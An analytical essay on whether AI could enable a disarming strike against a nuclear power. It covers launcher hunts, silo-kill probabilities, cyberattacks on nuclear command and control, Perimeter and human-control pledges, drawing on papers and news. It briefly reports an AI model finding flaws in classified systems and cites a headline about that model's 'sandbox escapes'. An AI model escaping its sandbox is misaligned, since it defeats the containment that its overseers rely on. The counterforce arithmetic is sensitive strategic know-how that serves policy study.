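In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition tried to stop Iraq from firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Its aircraft made about 1,500 strikes against the mobile launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what they hit was probably decoys or vehicles such as tanker trucks, which looked the same as launchers on radar and infrared sensors.

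Iraqi Scud crews hid until they were ready to fire, then drove away before aircraft could respond. Before the 2003 invasion, fifteen American intelligence agencies and commands worked together to map the roads and likely hiding places. They never found out how well this would have worked, because no Scuds appeared.

### The strikes on Iran's launchers

Israel did much better against Iran, at least by its own count. After the twelve-day war of June 2025, it said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and within about two weeks Israel estimated that they had destroyed 60%. A week later its estimate was two-thirds, while two Western estimates remained at 60%, according to Bloomberg's *Iran’s Missile Launcher Arsenal Holds Steady Despite Strikes* (2026). The two countries had probably destroyed the easiest targets first.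 Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Iran might be preserving the rest by firing less often. American commanders reported that Iran's missile and drone attacks had fallen by more than 80%, so the strikes had a real military effect even though many launchers survived.

In May, The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to classified American assessments, Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites. The White House insisted that Iran's military had been "crushed".

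If both figures were accurate, Iran went from having about 40% of its launchers to having 70% in two months. Tunnels probably account for much of the difference, though repairs and mistaken claims may account for some. i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile* explains that the United States was short of bombs that could reach deep bunkers, so planners often sealed the entrances instead of destroying what was inside. Satellite images later showed that Iran had dug out some of the entrances. Trapping a launcher for a week is useful in a conventional war, but a nuclear missile that emerges after a week can still destroy a city unless the attacker keeps watching the tunnel and strikes again.

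Even after more than eight months, American intelligence agencies could not say precisely how many missiles Iran had left. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports a low-confidence estimate of 1,500 to 2,500. Some of these missiles were new, since Iran was making about 50 a month, according to World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026).

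None of these figures separates AI's contribution from that of aircraft, satellites and spies. AI probably helped, because the American military has used it to analyze drone video since setting up Project Maven in 2017. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. The United States still could not do this in 2026, even against a country whose air defences it had largely destroyed.

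Neither hunt was a fair test of a strike on a nuclear power, which would be harder in some ways and easier in others. The attackers in Iraq and Iran had weeks to search, could learn from missile launches where to look, and could tolerate missing a launcher. A disarming strike would have to destroy nearly all the launchers before any of them fired. Russia and China also have much stronger air defences and far more territory than Iraq or Iran. But both hunts relied on conventional weapons, which have to hit a truck almost directly. Launchers for intercontinental missiles are also larger and fewer than Iran's, and in a surprise attack most of them would still be in garrison. The two wars are better evidence about a strike during a crisis, when the launchers have already dispersed.

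### Satellite and drone coverage of North Korea

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that nuclear forces are becoming much easier to destroy. Their 2017 article "The New Era of Counterforce" used maps and the known capabilities of sensors to estimate how much of North Korea's road network the United States could watch. They found that 20 radar satellites could make up to 50 passes a day, each covering at least 90% of the roads. Eight drones, four outside the country and four inside its airspace, could watch about 97% of the roads continuously.

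With fifty passes a day, a launcher would have about 29 minutes between passes, enough time to drive 19 kilometres and hide in a tunnel. The drones would close that gap if they survived. Even then, if 50 launchers were spread evenly along the roads, there would be only a 22% chance that none of them was on the unwatched 3%. With 200 launchers, the chance would be about 0.2%. Lieber and Press's result is also specific to a small country. They admit in a footnote that it can't be applied directly to Russia or China, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*.

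Cheaper satellites could extend the coverage. A radar satellite with a range of 1,000 kilometres can reach about 0.6% of the Earth's surface at any moment, so keeping every place within range would take at least 160 satellites, and probably several times that many. This is far fewer than the thousands of orbiting interceptors that a missile shield needs, because radar reaches much further than an interceptor can fly in two minutes. However, each satellite can examine only part of the area within its range in detail, and none can detect a launcher in a tunnel.

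Loss mainly objects that Lieber and Press assume any launcher a sensor picks up will also be recognised. Software has very few pictures of real launchers to learn from and an enormous number of other trucks. A system trained on such data can score well by almost never reporting a launcher. If developers add artificial pictures of launchers, the system may start mistaking ordinary trucks for launchers. A rival could also tamper with the training data or change how its launchers look.

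Some of his technical objections now look weak. He cites a theorem that no single algorithm is best at every problem, but an attacker needs only an algorithm that is very good at finding launchers. Recent AI systems also need fewer examples to learn to recognize a new object than systems did in 2019. His point about testing is harder to answer, because the attacker, like the owner of a missile shield, can't run a realistic trial without starting the war.

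### Why silos have become easier to destroy

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so destroying them depends on how close its warheads land. If R is the distance within which a warhead destroys the silo, and C is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land, the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo is about 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²). In the early 1980s, a half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of an American silo to destroy it. If half the warheads landed within 300 metres, the chance would be 50%. At 150 metres it would be 94%, and at 100 metres more than 99%. Accuracy matters much more than explosive power. R grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving C has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

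This is why Lieber and Press consider the improvement in guidance so important. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their 2017 article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90% chance today. They argue that warheads now almost never miss, so the remaining failures come from missiles or warheads that don't work.

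An attacker can make up for those failures by aiming several warheads at each silo. The next table shows the results for 200 silos if each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target and failures are independent.

| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Average number of silos surviving | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | practically zero |
| 2 | 400 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 600 | 0.2 | 82% |
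| 4 | 800 | 0.02 | 98% |

During the Cold War, planners doubted that they could use several warheads in this way because of "fratricide", in which the explosion of one warhead destroys or deflects the next. As Ludvik explains, Lieber and Press think accuracy has solved this problem, because the first warhead will destroy the silo if it works. The second is needed only if the first fails, and a warhead that fails before exploding can't harm the next one.

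Failures may not be independent, though. Leitenberg (2026) lists bias, fratricide, reliability and launch on warning as obstacles to a successful counterforce attack. Bias is an error that shifts all the warheads in the same direction, perhaps because nobody has flown these missiles along their wartime routes. Suppose half the warheads in the example above would normally land within 100 metres of the silo. A shared error of 300 metres would make more than half of them miss, and adding warheads would not correct it. Better navigation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Accuracy also doesn't help if the rival launches on warning.

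Most of the improvement in weapons' ability to destroy silos has already happened, so AI has less to contribute there than in the search for mobile launchers. It might make missiles more reliable, or guide conventional weapons accurately enough to destroy silos without a nuclear explosion.

### Low-yield weapons and civilian deaths

Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller weapons. A nuclear weapon that explodes high enough to keep its fireball off the ground lifts little soil and so creates little fallout. Lieber and Press argue that an accurate low-yield weapon can explode at that height and still destroy a silo. Pimpale estimates that very small, precise warheads could reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might find it easier to order a strike that would kill fewer civilians, though the lower death toll would not make the strike more likely to succeed.

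Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, write that the smallest American nuclear yield is equivalent to about 300 tons of TNT, roughly a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's, while the largest conventional bunker-busting bomb is equivalent to only 3 to 5 tons. They conclude that conventional weapons can't yet replace nuclear ones, because bad weather or jamming may spoil a conventional weapon's accuracy, and a launcher may have moved since it was last seen.

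Keeping casualties low is much harder when attacking mobile launchers. A weapon with a thousandth of the explosive power destroys trucks over about a hundredth of the area, so the barrage that took 45 large warheads per launcher would take about 4,500 small ones. An attacker could use small weapons only if it knew almost exactly where each launcher was. Otherwise it would have to use large warheads over wide areas, and many more civilians would die.

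### The debate over American nuclear primacy

Lieber and Press first made their case in *The End of MAD?* (2006), where they modeled an American surprise attack on Russia. They chose Russia because it was the hardest case. They concluded that the United States was close to nuclear primacy and could conceivably disarm both Russia and China. The result depended on surprise, and they thought a strike on a Russian force already on alert would probably fail.

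Podvig (2006), an expert on Russian nuclear forces, replied in *Open to question* that the case for US nuclear primacy relied on questionable assumptions about the state of those forces. Part of the evidence was that Russia had 58% fewer intercontinental missiles and 80% fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union once had. But a smaller force is not necessarily easier to destroy, especially if the country retires its oldest weapons first. Another objection was that hardly any dispute would be worth even a small risk of nuclear retaliation. Many Americans had also believed in the 1980s that nuclear primacy was close. According to Pimpale, a secret government study in 1983 suggested that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, though only under generous assumptions, and the US Navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time.

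By 2016 Lieber and Press thought they had underestimated American capabilities, but they also accepted that many countries could make their forces much safer given enough time and motivation. China has since built three silo fields, at Yumen, at Hami and near Ordos, with room for about 320 missiles in total. An attacker that didn't know which silos were empty would have to attack them all, which would take about 960 warheads at three per silo. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder et al. 2019), Snyder and Pelopidas also object that the 2017 article gave no valid technical basis for thinking that American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

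Ludvik accepts that more accurate weapons and better sensors are making arsenals less secure, but doubts that this will decide what governments do. Small nuclear powers have often had vulnerable arsenals, and stronger enemies have considered attacking them, but none has carried out a disarming strike. He attributes this to the threat of conventional retaliation and to alliances, geography and moral norms. Those restraints would probably matter less to a leader who expected a nuclear attack anyway. Loss warns that in such a crisis an AI-assisted strike could seem "good enough" if it reduced the damage, even though the same strike would never have seemed justified in peacetime.

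### Can deception defeat better computers?

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist disputes the idea that more sensors and better AI will eventually reveal every hidden missile. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review by Lin (2025), sets out the two parts of Geist's argument. First, some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information, and more data of the same kind may not reveal which parts to ignore. Second, even with accurate data, working out what is happening can take an impossible amount of computing. Each new observation rules out some explanations, but the computer also has to check it against everything else, and the work can grow faster than computing power.

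Matching satellite images illustrates both the strength and the limits of the computational argument. Suppose a satellite photographs 50 similar launchers on one pass and 50 on the next. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to pair them up, yet a standard algorithm can find the best pairing in a fraction of a second. For three or more passes at once, no known method always finds the best match quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But tracking software uses approximate methods that often work well.

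Lin notes that the mathematical result in Geist's general argument applies to the worst possible case, and that real battlefields may usually be easier. A nearly optimal answer may also take far less computing than the best one, so the result does not rule out good approximations. It does not guarantee them either, because for some problems of reasoning from uncertain evidence, even rough estimates are intractable in the worst case. An enemy would try to make the problem as hard as possible, but it has to do so with real trucks and roads, and it might not be able to produce the mathematically hardest cases.

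The more serious problem is that approximate answers may not be good enough for a disarming strike. An attacker that found 98 of 100 launchers would still face the other two, each of which might carry several warheads. Approximate answers could be enough for an attacker with a missile shield that could reliably stop the last few missiles, or for one that only wanted to limit the damage in a war it thought unavoidable.

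Geist's point about false data is stronger, because it doesn't depend on computing power. If a decoy looks the same as a launcher to every sensor the attacker has, no algorithm can tell them apart. The attacker can still destroy both, so the contest depends partly on cost. If each of 100 launchers had nine decoys and the attacker aimed two steerable weapons at every target, it would need 2,000 weapons instead of 200. AI could make decoys cheaper by designing them, driving them and generating convincing radio traffic around them. Geist calls systems that create such confusion "fog-of-war machines". *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) presents them as a reason to doubt that AI will make disarming strikes reliable.

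Lin adds that the defender knows its own launchers best and can test its countermeasures on them, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures will be. But the defender also has to guess which sensors the attacker has. A decoy that looks right on radar may look too cold on an infrared camera, or leave tracks too shallow for a 100-ton vehicle. A large AI lead would help the attacker find such differences faster than the defender could remove them. The defender must also keep a record of which trucks are real, and a spy who obtained it could expose every decoy.

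FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) observes that mobile missiles and the methods of finding them have developed in response to each other. AI will probably speed up the development of both. But decoys and tunnels do little to protect launchers that are still in garrison when an attack begins. A government worried about a surprise strike could keep more launchers on the road in peacetime, which would cost more and weaken its control over the warheads.

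## Attacking nuclear command and control

The crew of a mobile launcher hidden in a forest can't retaliate if they never receive an order to fire. An attacker that could stop a rival's launch orders might therefore escape retaliation without finding every weapon.

### What a state needs in order to retaliate

Before a state can retaliate, its leaders must know of the attack, someone with authority must decide how to respond, and its forces must receive an order they can recognise as genuine. In the United States, infrared satellites detect a missile launch within minutes, and radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missile. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. Command centres would send that order as a coded message to silos, bombers and submarines.

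Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the NC3 system. They explain that the system has to meet an "always/never" requirement: the president's order must always get through, and nobody must ever be able to launch a weapon without one. These goals conflict because each safeguard against a false order adds a step where a real one could fail.

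An attacker could try to blind a rival's sensors, kill its leaders or disrupt its communications, using bombs, jamming or hostile software. If the attack succeeded, it could stop all the rival's weapons at once. In the first example in this reference, an attacker that destroyed 95% of 300 weapons and intercepted 80% of the rest had a 5% chance of escaping untouched. If it also had a 90% chance of blocking every launch order, its chance of escaping untouched would rise to just over 90%.

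That calculation assumes the orders stay blocked until the attacker has destroyed the surviving weapons. Finding launchers that have dispersed could take days or weeks, and finding submarines could take months. If the orders reached the surviving weapons a day late, an average of three would get through even if the shield still worked.

### What AI has found in ordinary software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so they could fix their own systems first. Anthropic said the model had within weeks found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's last public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds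 Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

By May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch them*. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings in open-source projects that the model had rated as serious, and confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were serious. Britain's AI Security Institute said Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-stage simulated attacks.

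One flaw, in a cryptography library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker set up a convincing imitation of a bank's website, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026). The developers have since fixed it. Nuclear forces use their own codes, but they also depend on telling genuine messages from forged ones. In November Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos 5.2, was better at finding flaws, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026).

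Mythos has also found flaws in classified government systems. In June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), said at a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official was more cautious in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, saying that Mythos had found certain flaws within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. Neither account mentions nuclear command systems, so the test is weak evidence of how well those systems would withstand an attack.

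### Why nuclear networks are harder to attack

An attacker trying to break into a rival's launch network would face a harder task than Mythos did in these tests. Mythos mostly examined open-source programs, which anyone can read, or systems whose owners had given it access. A nuclear power keeps its code secret and much of its equipment separate from the internet, so the attacker might have neither the code nor a connection to the network. The attacker also couldn't practise on the real network, and each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

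Keeping a system off the internet does not guarantee its safety. Around 2010, a program called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet. Nuclear networks are also becoming less isolated and more like ordinary ones. Cortino and Murphy warn that the United States is moving nuclear communications to internet-like networks that may be unproven in wartime conditions. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, adds that replacing analog equipment with digital could make the system faster and more resilient but also creates new weaknesses. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems and that many ordinary military networks feed into them.

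Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the damage an attack can do depends partly on the network's layout. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but much of it may fail if an attacker disables one hub. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them can keep working after losing many of those nodes. Schneider expects the second kind to resist cyberattack best if it is also separate from conventional military networks, though this design would be the most expensive and least efficient.

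If an order can travel by five independent routes and the attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each one, it has a 59% chance of blocking all five. To have a 90% chance of blocking all five, it would need about a 98% chance on each route. But if all five routes used the same flawed software, a single attack might block them all, so the defender gains more from different designs than from extra copies of one design.

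The United States has command centres at the Pentagon and in Nebraska, and aircraft that can take over if an attack destroys both. In the 1960s it also developed a missile that would have broadcast launch orders to other forces. Britain has a simpler safeguard, sealed letters in which each prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An attacker can't intercept these orders because they are already on board, but the commander must first conclude that nobody is left to send new ones.

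### Repairing flaws and recovering from an attack

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon does not prioritize nuclear operations in its use of AI but has made some progress in applying AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The NSA has used Mythos to scan its own systems, but it is unclear whether the US government has used the model offensively, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*.

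A defender can read all its own code and replace any part it doesn't trust. But The Decoder reports that Mythos finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Repairs to a nuclear system also need unusual care, because a mistake could block a real order or let through a false one.

A lead in AI could give an attacker a large advantage. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in a slightly earlier version. The comparison is rough because the code had changed, but it suggests that a defender using an older model could miss most of the flaws that an attacker with a newer one would find.

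Such a lead may not last long, though. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders wrote to the US government in June that Mythos models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". A government also cannot assume it will always have access to its own country's best models. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration.

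Even a successful cyberattack may not disable a network for long, because operators can restart equipment, replace it or send messages by another route. Iran, for example, replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged. An attacker would therefore still have to destroy the rival's weapons before communications recovered, including submarines and mobile launchers that it would first have to find. A cyberattack could give the attacker more time to find and destroy these weapons, but it would help most against weapons whose positions the attacker already knew.

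The attacker could not be sure its method still worked, because a routine software update might close off its access unnoticed. Even the owner of a network may not know how well it would perform in a war. The results of American tests are secret, and the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* argues that official methods may overstate how reliable the system would be in wartime.

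### Delegation, launch on warning and Perimeter

A cyberattack that could not prevent retaliation might still provoke a nuclear war. Schneider describes the concern that a state might use its weapons first because it no longer trusts its ability to retaliate. The danger is greatest with a weaker state such as North Korea, whose 2022 nuclear law allows pre-emptive use. The law also provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command and control system.

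The attacker might not intend to interfere with nuclear weapons. Some satellites and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to win a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one. A government that discovers an intruder in its network also can't easily tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to disable the network later.

There is some evidence that governments would show restraint. Schneider cites studies of past cyber operations, war games and surveys, which found little sign that cyberattacks make crises more violent. But no attacker is known to have disabled a nuclear power's command system, so past cases don't show how a government would react if it thought it was about to lose control of its weapons.

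A government that fears an attack on its nuclear command and control could delegate the authority to launch. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack prevented them from reaching him. Delegation makes retaliation harder to prevent but increases the risk of unauthorised use. If ten commanders each had an independent 1% chance of firing by mistake in a crisis, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%.

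The government could also rely more on launch on warning, to send its orders before the attack reached its command posts. This would make leaders depend heavily on sensors that an enemy might have tampered with. Schneider thinks the most dangerous attacks are those that exploit a state's trust in its data. China said in a November 2025 white paper that it was improving its early warning and command and control. The Arms Control Association describes this as a response to American nuclear and missile-defence programmes.

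Automation is the third option, and the Soviet Union partly adopted it in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that Perimeter, once someone had activated it, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on the presumption that the leaders were dead. Some form of the system may still be in use.

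Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who believed that their forces would retaliate without them had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the system could have misread an accidental explosion and a broken communications link as an attack. The officer in the bunker was the last protection against that error and would have had little information to help him correct it.

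A fully automatic system would remove that officer as well. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake each year, the chance over 50 years would be about 5%. A few American writers still think their country needs something like Perimeter. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that such a system would help deter a nuclear attack on Washington.

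### Would automated threats be more believable?

Automation might also appeal to an aggressor. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed opponent may seem to be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. The risk of retaliation would not stop a computer unless its designers had programmed it to take that risk into account. *Delegating Destruction* tests whether people therefore take automated threats more seriously.

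The study asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In this scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide himself whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the second, the automated system was switched on.

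Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they randomly assigned 800 members of the public to one version or the other. In February 2024 they repeated this with about 1,060 people, leaving out a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024 they showed both versions, in random order, to 117 members of Parliament.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it |
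|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher when automated | Lower; strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher when automated | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament | About 39% for both versions | About 9 percentage points lower when automated |

The public thus found the automated threats more credible. Members of Parliament did not, but they were still less willing to defy them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would make Britain's backing down easier to explain to voters.

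In the first public sample, automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. This perceived risk could make a threat more frightening but could also discourage a leader from building the system. The members of Parliament did not think automation made an accident more likely.

The effects are large enough to matter, but they come from responses to a hypothetical crisis. In a real one, Russia would have to convince NATO that it had switched the system on and that Putin would not switch it off. Under either threat, 42% to 47% of the first sample still supported military action. The study examined a threat meant to protect a conquest, so it does not directly measure how well automation would deter a disarming strike.

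### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. American officials then spent about two years trying to get a similar commitment from China, according to ChinaTalk. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

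The statement is not binding. As far as the hosts of a 2026 Lawfare podcast knew, President Trump had not rescinded it. In May 2026, his administration repeated the American promise in a report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China wrote in its November 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility and keep all relevant weapons under their control.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (reviewed July 2026) lists related statements by Russia, India and Pakistan. Russia told the same conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But the major nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or rules for using AI in nuclear operations, and are not holding talks on how to apply or enforce the principle.

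A frightened government could keep these promises and still delegate authority to more officers or launch on warning, as long as a human made the final decision. Perimeter itself would arguably comply, because an officer had to give the order. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, worries more about AI in the intelligence and warning systems that inform leaders, who may not know that it has shaped what they see. A pledge about the final decision does little to protect against that. Even a stricter pledge would be hard to verify, because a state could change its launch software without inspectors or satellites seeing any difference.

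## Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear power?

Used alone, missile shields, submarine hunting, strikes on launchers and silos, and attacks on command systems would each probably leave a nuclear power able to retaliate. But a state with a large AI lead could try them all together, so that each made up for some of the others' failures. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an early statement of the strongest view, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that a lead in superintelligence could let a state disarm its nuclear rivals. Govind Pimpale and James Fearon have each since assessed the combined campaign, and they reached opposite conclusions.

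### Pimpale's campaign

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time. It would have to prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any surviving missiles. It would also have to overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral and political aversion to using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that these requirements have protected nuclear powers because they are too expensive to meet, not because they are physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

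If only one side had such AI, it might reverse the cost-exchange ratio. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the ratio is ten. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 and the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be 0.1, and the rival could no longer overwhelm the defense by building more missiles.

Pimpale's earlier, longer study assumes only AI agents that can do most office work and programming, not superintelligence. He thinks that only the United States and China could attempt the campaign, and that it would take two to five years once one of them had a large enough lead. The attack would be easiest in peacetime, when most of the rival's weapons are at known sites. The shield would then have to stop perhaps a few dozen missiles rather than a whole arsenal.

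The claim that cost is the only barrier is more plausible for some parts of this campaign than for others. A state with more money can buy more warheads to target silos and more satellites to watch roads, but it can't buy a submarine detector that nobody knows how to build. Pimpale himself accepts that several of the known detection methods have hard physical limits. The nuclear taboo is also a barrier other than cost, although he thinks accurate low-yield weapons would weaken it by killing fewer civilians.

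### How much cheaper could the hardware get?

Pimpale supports the tenfold estimate with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and sales take another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes on producing and launching rockets, including materials, parts, technicians and production engineers. The table shows how far total costs would fall at each end of that range.

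| What AI eliminates | If production is 51% of spending | If production is 31% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| All research and overheads | 2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| All research and overheads, and half of production costs | 3.9-fold | 6.5-fold |
| All research and overheads, and 80% of production costs | 9.8-fold | 16-fold |

Even if research and administration were free, costs would therefore fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production to become 68% to 80% cheaper. Research would still cost something, because part of its budget pays for propellant, hardware and test facilities.

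These shares also overstate what AI would save on a weapon made in huge numbers. Companies that make few rockets have to recover a lot of research spending from each one. A state building 100,000 interceptors would divide the design cost among so many that production would make up nearly all of the price of each.

Pimpale's best reply is that the price of the parts a manufacturer buys also includes a lot of design work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its camera, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the difference pays for research and qualification tests, and the maker has to recover those costs from few sales. This is a good reason to expect large savings on parts. But an order for 100,000 star trackers would bring the price down without AI, and a rival that placed an equally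 large order would save just as much.

Pimpale also expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall 23-fold, from $70 million to about $3 million. AI would account for only about a sixfold drop, because he thinks an efficient company could already make one for a quarter of today's price. Each interceptor needs a silo that costs about $21 million, and AI would hardly reduce that, because most of the cost is materials and manual labour. The price of an interceptor with its silo would therefore fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. If ten interceptors could share one $21 million structure, each would cost about $5 million, including its share of the structure.

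If ground-based interceptors cost $5 million each, stopping a missile could, under favourable conditions, cost less than deploying it. Suppose a missile and its silo cost the rival $200 million, and the missile carries three warheads. Current interceptors have about a 55% chance of hitting a warhead, so the defence would need four shots at each warhead to be 96% sure of stopping it. The twelve interceptors would cost $1.1 billion today, for a cost-exchange ratio of 5.5, but only about $60 million at the lower price, for a ratio of 0.3. If each warhead came with ten decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, the ratio would rise to more than three. Cheap interceptors would therefore achieve what Pimpale expects only if they could also recognise decoys, or if each could carry many small kill vehicles.

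Pimpale budgets $20 billion for 100,000 space-based interceptors, or $200,000 each including launch. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $22 million each, 110 times as much. However, Pimpale assumes that stopping ten missiles fired from one place would take all 100,000 interceptors, while CBO assumes 7,800. At a tenth of CBO's price, 7,800 interceptors would cost about $17 billion, close to Pimpale's total. At a third to half of CBO's price, they would cost roughly $55 billion to $85 billion, which either superpower could still afford.

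A state could probably afford a shield against the missiles of one overlooked submarine even if the saving were less than tenfold. The size of the saving matters most if the first strike goes badly. If 100 missiles survived, the satellites would cost about $170 billion with a tenfold saving, but $540 billion to $860 billion with a two- to threefold one.

### Fearon's case that retaliation would survive

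The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the major powers' vulnerability to one another. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He defines AGI broadly enough to include superintelligence.

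His main argument is that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, from sensors and software to missiles and the people or machines that operate them. In 2006, Lieber and Press modelled a surprise attack on Russia that, according to Pimpale, had 799 aimpoints and used 2,890 warheads, nearly five times as many as China has in total.

If an attack required 1,000 independent steps to all succeed, a 99.9% chance at each step would give only a 37% chance overall. A 90% chance overall would require about 99.99% at each step. But if the attacker had a backup for each step, giving it two independent ways to succeed, each with a 99.9% chance, the overall chance would be 99.9%. The number of steps is therefore less of an obstacle than Fearon suggests. The attacker's greater problem is a fault that affects both a method and its backup, such as a wrong belief about where the rival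 keeps its weapons.

Fearon also points out that some things are unpredictable to any intelligence. For example, a general could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could know the result until the order went out. The crew of a mobile launcher could pick hiding places the same way. But an attacker with continuous radar coverage could watch where the launcher went instead of predicting it, so random choices would protect launchers less as the gaps in coverage shrank.

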